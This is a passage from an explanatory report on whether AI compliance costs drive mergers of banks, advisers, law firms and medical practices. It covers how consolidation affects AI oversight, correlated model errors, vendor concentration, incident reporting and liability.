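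AI compliance duties explain neither the timing of bank mergers nor which banks sell. The number of banks had been falling for about four decades when examiners began to ask about generative AI. Most sellers are community banks, while the heaviest expectations for checking models fall on the largest banks.

Sales of investment advisory firms have grown more steadily, from about 100 in 2018 to more than 250 in 2024, according to the consulting firm DeVoe & Company. The most obvious reason is succession. The research firm Cerulli Associates has estimated that more than a third of financial advisers will retire within ten years, and many own small firms that their junior colleagues cannot afford to buy.

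Private equity supplies much of the money for these mergers. It combines small firms into a large one because buyers pay more per dollar of profit for large firms. Suppose an investor pays $3 million, or six times yearly profit, for an adviser that earns $500,000, and the combined group later sells for twelve times profit. The adviser's share is then worth $6 million. If the group also eliminates $60,000 a year that the adviser spent on a full AI compliance program, its share is worth another $720,000. Eliminating a $3,000 program would add $36,000. AI compliance could therefore noticeably raise the price of a small adviser if regulators required the full program, but they have not, and sales of firms were growing for years before AI duties existed.

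### Data that would settle the question

Sellers' stated reasons will probably never settle whether AI compliance costs are driving mergers. Owners rarely say they sold because they could not afford the paperwork, and no survey of sellers has included AI compliance as a possible answer. The AMA could add the cost of AI tools and the work of checking them to its list of reasons for selling. Bar associations and bank supervisors could ask sellers about both as well.

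Researchers could get better evidence by following firms from year to year, starting before the owners look for a buyer. For each firm, they would need the number of professionals, the owners' ages, the AI tools in use and what the firm pays for them. They would also need the hours spent on vetting, monitoring and documentation, recorded separately from the price of the tools, and the date an examiner, insurer or client first asked for proof of that work. Besides mergers, they would need to count closures and lawyers or doctors who leave for larger firms.

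Detecting a small effect of AI duties on consolidation requires a large sample. If about 6.4 percent of independent medical practices sell or close each year, and AI duties raise that to 7.4 percent, a study would need about 10,000 practices with the duties and 10,000 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in a single year. A national database could provide that many. Law has only a few dozen mergers a year, so a study of law firms would have to follow individual lawyers through bar registers.

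Researchers also need some firms to face the duties earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their finances. Malpractice insurance could create that difference in timing. If a large insurer started to require proof of AI controls at renewal, firms whose policies renew in January would have to produce it months before those that renew in the fall. Researchers could then use a difference-in-differences design to compare sales, closures and departures in the two groups over those months. The gap would be short, but a firm that responds by giving up its AI tool or calling a broker would probably do so around the time the renewal form arrives.

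## What concentration would mean for AI oversight and accountability

Finance, law and medicine are consolidating, whether or not AI compliance costs are the cause. If those costs add even a little to the trend, more professionals will work in large organizations and use tools someone else chose. This could make clients safer or less safe, depending largely on whether large firms check their tools better than small ones do and whether regulators can hold large firms to account.

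### Do large firms control AI better?

A large firm can notice a fault sooner because it sees more cases. Suppose an AI tool makes a serious mistake in 1 percent of its drafts, and an update raises that to 2 percent. A reviewer must check about 800 drafts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. A solo professional who checks five drafts a day needs 160 working days, but a firm of 100 such professionals needs two days.

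The large firm gets this advantage only if it records the mistakes its staff find. The Financial Reporting Council's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how Britain's six largest audit firms manage the software that helps them assess risks and gather evidence. Such a program might search all of a company's accounting entries for unusual ones, sometimes with machine learning. The review by the council, which regulates auditors, reports that all six firms tested tools before releasing them, though some had no written policy for doing so. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. The firms mostly counted how many teams used the popular tools, typically to manage software licenses.

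Firms also did little testing after release. Most retested a tool only when it changed, and they usually relied on the employee in charge of the tool to notice the change. One firm required a new test at least every three years. Only two wrote a tool's limitations into the approval form, while the others left them to training and guidance. All six still had to adapt their approval process to AI, and the FRC urged them to do so quickly because audit teams were already using AI tools.

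The FRC collected this information in 2024, so the firms may have improved since. Most of the tools were conventional data analysis, which gives the same answer to the same question every time and needs less monitoring than a language model. The FRC did not examine small audit firms, which may well monitor their tools less. Still, these six firms had the staff, the data and a regulator asking questions, and none of them had measured how the tools affected audit quality.

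Evidence on audit quality in general is more favorable to large firms. According to ICAEW's *FRC publishes annual audit firm inspection results* (2025), the FRC saw a risk that the largest firms were pulling further ahead of other firms that audit listed companies, banks and insurers. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) found that most of the largest firms were strengthening their quality systems, but that inspection results still varied from firm to firm.

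Financial advisers vary even more. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7 percent of US advisers had a public record of misconduct, such as customer disputes that ended in a settlement. At some of the largest firms, the share was above 15 percent. Chicago Booth's *Does Your Financial Adviser 'Specialize in Misconduct'?* lists Oppenheimer first, at 19.6 percent, followed by First Allied Securities, Wells Fargo Advisors, UBS and Cetera. Oppenheimer said at the time that it had changed its leadership and invested in compliance.

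That ranking covers only firms with at least 1,000 advisers, so it does not show that large firms are worse than small ones. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and many found new ones within a year, typically at smaller firms that already employed more people with similar records. Firms of every size seem to differ in how much misconduct they tolerate, and they may differ just as much in how seriously they take an AI policy. Written controls can help, as the fall in customer complaints after the 2014 broker rule suggests, but a client cannot infer good controls from a firm's size.

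Lawmakers who want better control of AI can either require more governance inside each firm or give outside testers access to the tools. An AI committee costs a small firm far more per professional than it costs a large one, and the FRC's findings suggest that even a well-staffed firm may not measure results. Outside testing would serve firms of all sizes, but it needs the vendor's cooperation or a legal right of access.

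Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, built a theoretical model of what such a right could achieve. A vendor decides how much effort e to put into making its tool safer, and a penalty follows only if somebody has evidence of harm. Its best choice is

e = (λF/k)(H + Δ),

up to the point where no risk remains. Here λF is the size of the penalty and k reflects how fast the cost of safety work rises. H is the vendor's exposure through its own disclosures and its customer's monitoring, and Δ is its exposure through independent audits.

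In the numerical example, λF/k is 1 and a tool has a 60 percent chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing. A customer that would find it very hard to change vendors barely monitors the tool, because it could do little with what it learned. H is then about 0.23, so the risk falls only to 37 percent. If switching is easier, the customer monitors more and the risk falls to 27 percent. Adding independent audits with a Δ of 1 eliminates the risk. By the formula, a Δ of about 0.42 would be enough even for the customer that would struggle to switch, which may describe many small practices.

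These numbers are only illustrative, and the result assumes that the auditors are competent and independent. Burnat and Davidson cite the economist Jean Tirole's argument that an audited company can win over its auditors. A testing laboratory that depends on vendors for its income would clearly be at risk of this.

### Are fewer firms easier to supervise?

Suppose a regulator can inspect 500 small firms a year and oversees 5,000. It can then inspect each firm once every ten years. If the 5,000 merge into 500 larger firms that each take three times as long to inspect, it can inspect each one every three years.

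More attention from regulators seems to protect clients. In 2012, the Dodd-Frank Act moved oversight of US investment advisers managing between $25 million and $100 million from the SEC to state regulators. The advisers' duties to clients stayed the same, so the move is a rare test of the effect of supervision alone. *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) compares 2,089 firms that moved with 4,683 that stayed with the SEC and managed less than $1 billion.

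In a typical year between 2009 and 2014, about 1.07 percent of individual advisers at these firms received a customer complaint. At the firms that moved, the share rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the others, or 30 to 40 percent of the usual rate. Complaints at the firms that moved also more often cited breaches of the adviser's duty to put clients first. Complaints were falling overall after the financial crisis, so the relative increase does not necessarily mean that their absolute number rose.

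Complaints rose most in states whose regulators had the fewest staff per adviser, the slowest budget growth and the lowest salaries. If the gap had opened because state regulators were better than the SEC at encouraging clients to complain, complaints should have risen most where regulators had the most resources. The effect was also larger for firms far from the regulator's office and for those whose clients were probably less sophisticated. Part of the gap may exist because the SEC supervised its remaining advisers better once it had fewer of them, but that would also suggest that attention per firm matters.

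Small firms often answer to the regulators with the least money. State agencies, the main supervisors of many small banks, have only just received their examination questions on AI. Charoenwong and colleagues cite separate research in which banks made riskier loans under state supervision. If small banks and advisers joined larger firms under federal supervision, their clients might be better protected. But the mergers would also bring risks, since Charoenwong and colleagues cite other research which found that misconduct spread between brokers through mergers. States could provide the same protection without mergers by hiring more examiners.

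The argument against relying on a few large firms is that regulators may be unable to punish them. When prosecutors charged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen over its work for Enron in 2002, the firm collapsed, and the Supreme Court overturned its conviction too late to save it. That left four large global audit firms. In 2005, KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters and paid $456 million, but prosecutors agreed not to take it to trial. Many observers thought prosecutors feared leaving large companies with only three audit firms to choose from. In 2013 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute.

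Consolidation could make it harder for regulators to restrict the use of AI. A medical board can suspend a solo doctor who signs AI-drafted notes without reading them, and patients can go elsewhere. Agencies have a much harder time stopping a hospital group from using a tool that all its clinics use, especially if the group owns the only hospital in the county.

Regulators may also come to share the views of the firms they supervise, which economists call regulatory capture. With AI, this would most likely happen because regulators rely on firms for expertise. A few large firms and vendors employ most of the specialists, so an agency that wants to understand a tool may have to ask the company it is inspecting. The evidence for this is mostly theoretical, but financial regulators depend heavily on what firms choose to tell them. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial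 regulators internationally, received 28 responses to a survey of its members early in 2025. According to the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), most of the AI reporting that supervisors requested was voluntary. Authorities also used different definitions of AI, which made their results hard to compare.

The FRC's review of the audit firms shows some of the strengths and weaknesses of supervising a small group. The regulator could question every firm in the group, inspect their documents and compare their practices. It published its findings 14 months after its first request and did not disclose which firm did what, so companies could not use them to choose an auditor. It also said that the good practices it described were not requirements. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, hundreds of small audit firms left the market,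 which left inspectors with fewer firms to visit and the remaining small clients with fewer auditors to choose from.

Governments can supervise small firms better by paying for more examiners or by letting examiners inspect the firms' vendors. One inspection of an AI company could cover thousands of its customers, large and small, without requiring any firms to merge. US bank regulators can already examine many of the companies that provide services to banks. The SEC has no equivalent power over the companies that sell software to investment advisers, so even a two-person advisory firm has to question its own vendors.

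### One mistake in a hundred firms

Small firms with separate owners can still make the same mistake on the same day if they use the same tool. Suppose 100 lenders receive a new kind of forged payslip, and each has a 1 percent chance of accepting it. On average, one lender accepts it whether the lenders judge independently, share five tools or all use one, but the spread of outcomes is very different.

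| | 100 firms judging independently | Five tools with 20 firms each | One tool for all 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms that err | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no firm errs | 37% | 95% | 99% |
| Chance that at least 20 firms err | Practically zero | 4.9% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 err | Practically zero | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 4.4 | 9.9 |

The standard deviation measures how far the number of errors typically strays from the average. For n firms with an error rate p, it is

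√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)),

where ρ is the correlation between any two firms' errors. With independent firms ρ is 0, and with one shared tool it is 1. If ρ is 0.5, the standard deviation is already 7.1, so it takes only a moderate correlation to lose most of the benefit of having many firms.

Clustered errors can be easier to catch and fix than scattered ones. If a hundred lenders accept the same forgery, they will probably notice a pattern, and the vendor can correct the tool for all of them at once, whereas scattered errors may go unnoticed for years. But a cluster can do damage that the same number of scattered errors would not. If one lender fails, its customers can borrow from another, and a supervisor can see that its losses are out of line. Neither is possible if every lender has the same losses.

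### Good for each firm, bad for all of them

The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that a shared tool can look like the best choice for each firm and still make society worse off, a problem known as algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a theoretical study, credits them with formalizing it.

When clinics adopt the same AI tool, a second medical opinion can become less reliable even if each clinic becomes more accurate. In a hypothetical example, a doctor misses 8 percent of tumors on a scan and an AI tool misses 5 percent. A patient has the same scan read at two clinics, and the doctors' errors are independent of each other and of the tool's. If both clinics rely on their doctors, they both miss the tumor 0.64 percent of the time. If one clinic switches to the tool, that falls to 0.4 percent. If both switch to the same tool, it rises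 to 5 percent, over seven times the rate when both relied on doctors.

Professions depend on other people checking their work. For example, an opposing law firm found the false citations in Sullivan & Cromwell's bankruptcy motion. If both sides check citations with software built on the same model, their programs are more likely to miss the same errors.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues raised the concern in 2022 that a borrower or job applicant may be rejected everywhere because every firm uses the same model, an outcome they call systemic exclusion. They also hypothesized that models built from shared components tend to produce the same results, even if different firms operate them. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg later argued that a shared model can help applicants on average, because those who get offers tend to get several and can choose the one they like best.

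### How alike are different AI models?

Firms could reduce this risk by using models from different companies, provided the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

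Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed on more wrong answers. But more accurate models also agreed more, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern holds, it will become harder to choose a tool that is both the best and different from everybody else's as models improve.

Using one model to check another has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others and found that it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. A law firm that uses a second AI to review the first one's brief gets some protection, but less than it might expect from using two different brands.

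How much of this agreement counts as monoculture is open to dispute. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any such measurement depends on what one assumes independent models would have done and on which models and questions one includes. For example, if 70 percent of mistaken models would independently choose the same tempting wrong answer, and the rest would split evenly between the other two wrong answers, two mistaken models will agree 53.5 percent of the time without having anything in common. Random guessing is therefore a low baseline, and some of the 60 percent probably comes from the questions rather than the models.

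The same caution applies to a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which 20 employers each picked an AI model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers had picked applicants at random. But if all 20 employers had ranked the applicants perfectly, 75 percent would have got no interview, since every employer would have invited the same people. A high rate of rejection by every employer is evidence of shared error only if the rejected applicants were suitable.

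*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. These correlations are weak evidence that the models share particular flaws, because each error is the forecast minus the actual outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters whose answers varied independently around 50 percent, by about 15 points, would have errors that correlate at about 0.92. The study lists overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar designs as possible explanations for the correlations.

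For a supervisor, the fact that many firms make the same error may matter more than the cause. If 100 firms get the same case wrong because it is difficult, their clients suffer just as much as if the firms had bought the same faulty product. But the cause affects the remedy, because requiring firms to use different vendors would not help much with cases that mislead every model.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

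Financial authorities have begun to treat reliance on a few AI companies as a risk to the whole financial system, though they worry about breakdowns and cyberattacks at least as much as about wrong answers. The Financial Stability Board found in 2025 that financial firms seemed to be adopting generative AI cautiously and still made limited use of it for critical work. But authorities found dependence on outside suppliers and correlated behavior in markets among the hardest risks to monitor, and few of those the board surveyed collected any data on such correlations.

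Regulators' warnings have since grown stronger. In June 2026 the FSB consulted on twelve sound practices for financial firms that use AI, including managing concentration in their supply chains, according to Orrick (2026). FSB chair Andrew Bailey urged firms in a letter to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms", as Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. In November the European Central Bank (ECB) warned in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that heavy reliance on a small cluster of outside providers increases operational risk. ECB research published that month found that a shared technology can expose firms to common risks even if they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

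A thousand solo lawyers who all subscribe to one research tool have the same exposure to its errors as one firm with a thousand lawyers. Consolidation could even reduce shared errors. The FRC found that most of the largest audit firms preferred to develop new tools themselves, while smaller firms were more likely to buy from outside vendors. Ten large firms with ten different systems would share fewer errors than a thousand small firms that subscribe to the same one, unless all ten systems run on the same underlying model.

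Preserving small firms is therefore a poor way to prevent correlated errors. Incident reporting addresses the problem more directly. Suppose a tool makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 cases, and 400 small practices each use it for 500 cases a year. Each practice will see the mistake about once every two years and may put it down to chance. Across the 400 practices, it will happen about 200 times a year, and even if staff report only one case in twenty, a central office would receive about ten similar reports a year.

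In Burnat and Davidson's model, incident reports also push the vendor to make its tool safer, because they create evidence the vendor does not control. To be useful, reports would have to name the tool and its version, and the office collecting them would need to know how many firms use it. Most small firms would not report without a short form and some protection from punishment for reporting their own errors.

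### Who answers for a mistake?

A solo lawyer who uses AI chooses the tool, checks the draft and signs the brief. If a citation is invented, that lawyer alone answers to the judge, the client, the insurer and the bar. In a large organization, several people share those decisions. A hospital's managers may choose the scribe, negotiate the contract and set the doctors' schedules, while the doctor signs the note.

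Employed doctors have some protection, because American courts generally hold employers liable for their employees' negligence at work and hospitals commonly pay for their doctors' malpractice insurance. For *Physician Experiences in Health System-Owned Practices and Independent Practices* (2026), McCleskey, DeYoreo and colleagues interviewed 30 primary care physicians in spring 2024, half employed by health systems and half independent. The employed physicians described greater legal and financial protection but less say over scheduling and operations. They also worked in cultures that emphasized productivity, while the independent physicians put more weight on time with patients.

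The interviews were not about AI, and 30 volunteers cannot represent a profession. But control over the schedule affects how carefully a doctor can check an AI draft. Suppose a doctor spends two hours a day writing notes for 20 patients. With an AI scribe, the doctor only has to read the notes, which takes two minutes each if done carefully. Managers who assume it takes one minute will expect to save 100 minutes and may add five 20-minute visits. The doctor then signs 25 notes but has only 20 minutes to read them, or 48 seconds each.

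An independent doctor could make the same choice, and might be more tempted because, as the practice's owner, the doctor would keep the income from the extra visits. Employed professionals can sometimes resist together, as in the health system whose unions negotiated a pilot before any wider use of a scribe. Independent professionals have another reason to be careful, because they lose fees when unhappy clients leave. Some evidence from brokers supports this. Charoenwong and colleagues cite a study by Christopher Clifford and William Gerken in which firms that let brokers "own" their client relationships had a customer complaint rate 0.29 percentage points lower, a difference about as large as the effect of the move to state supervision.

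The vendor usually pays little after a mistake. Suppose an error causes a $500,000 loss and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees for the tool, which are $20,000. The professional's insurance has a $10,000 deductible, the part of a claim that the firm pays itself.

| Who pays | Solo whose insurer covers AI | Solo whose insurer excludes AI | Firm of 1,000 whose insurer excludes AI |
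|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Insurer | $470,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Firm | $10,000 | $480,000 | $480,000 |
| Firm's cost per professional | $10,000 | $480,000 | $480 |

The large firm also makes more mistakes, so its average cost per professional may not be lower. If each professional has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an error each year, the large firm should expect to pay for about one a year. A solo practitioner has the same average cost but faces a small chance of ruin. In the United States, professionals generally remain personally liable for their own malpractice even if they practice through a company. If professional liability insurers widely excluded AI-related claims, solos would therefore have a strong reason to join a large firm, probably stronger than the cost of writing an AI policy.

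The large firm's protection depends on its errors being independent. If one faulty update leads all 1,000 professionals to make the same $500,000 mistake, the loss is $500 million. Insurers face the same danger across all their customers, which is probably one reason some have drafted exclusions.

Licensing bodies add to the mismatch between control and responsibility. Medical boards license doctors, not the managers who choose a hospital's software, and most state bars can discipline lawyers but not law firms. The person with the least say over the tool may therefore be the only one who can lose a license. Regulators in some other fields also hold organizations accountable. ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* emphasizes that using AI leaves accountability unchanged for both the audit firm and the individual responsible for the audit. British financial regulators also hold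 named senior managers accountable. A similar rule for hospitals could require one named manager to answer for the choice of each AI tool and for the time staff get to check its output.

Lawmakers could also put duties on the vendors themselves. The EU's revised product liability rules, due to apply from December 9, 2026, treat software, including AI, as a product. Under these rules, a patient injured by a defective tool could claim compensation from its maker, but a client who loses only money could not. In Burnat and Davidson's model, making vendors pay for harm works even when outsiders cannot inspect the tool, because the penalty depends on the outcome rather than on what an auditor finds.

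Making vendors liable for errors may lead professionals to check less carefully, so the person who signs the work would still have to be responsible for reviewing it. Vendors would also raise their prices to cover the risk, and small vendors might be unable to insure against it. Lawmakers could limit that effect by requiring every vendor to carry a modest minimum of liability insurance and having an industry fund pay for larger losses. Without such an arrangement, a rule that protects small professional firms from their vendors' mistakes could leave them with fewer vendors to choose from.
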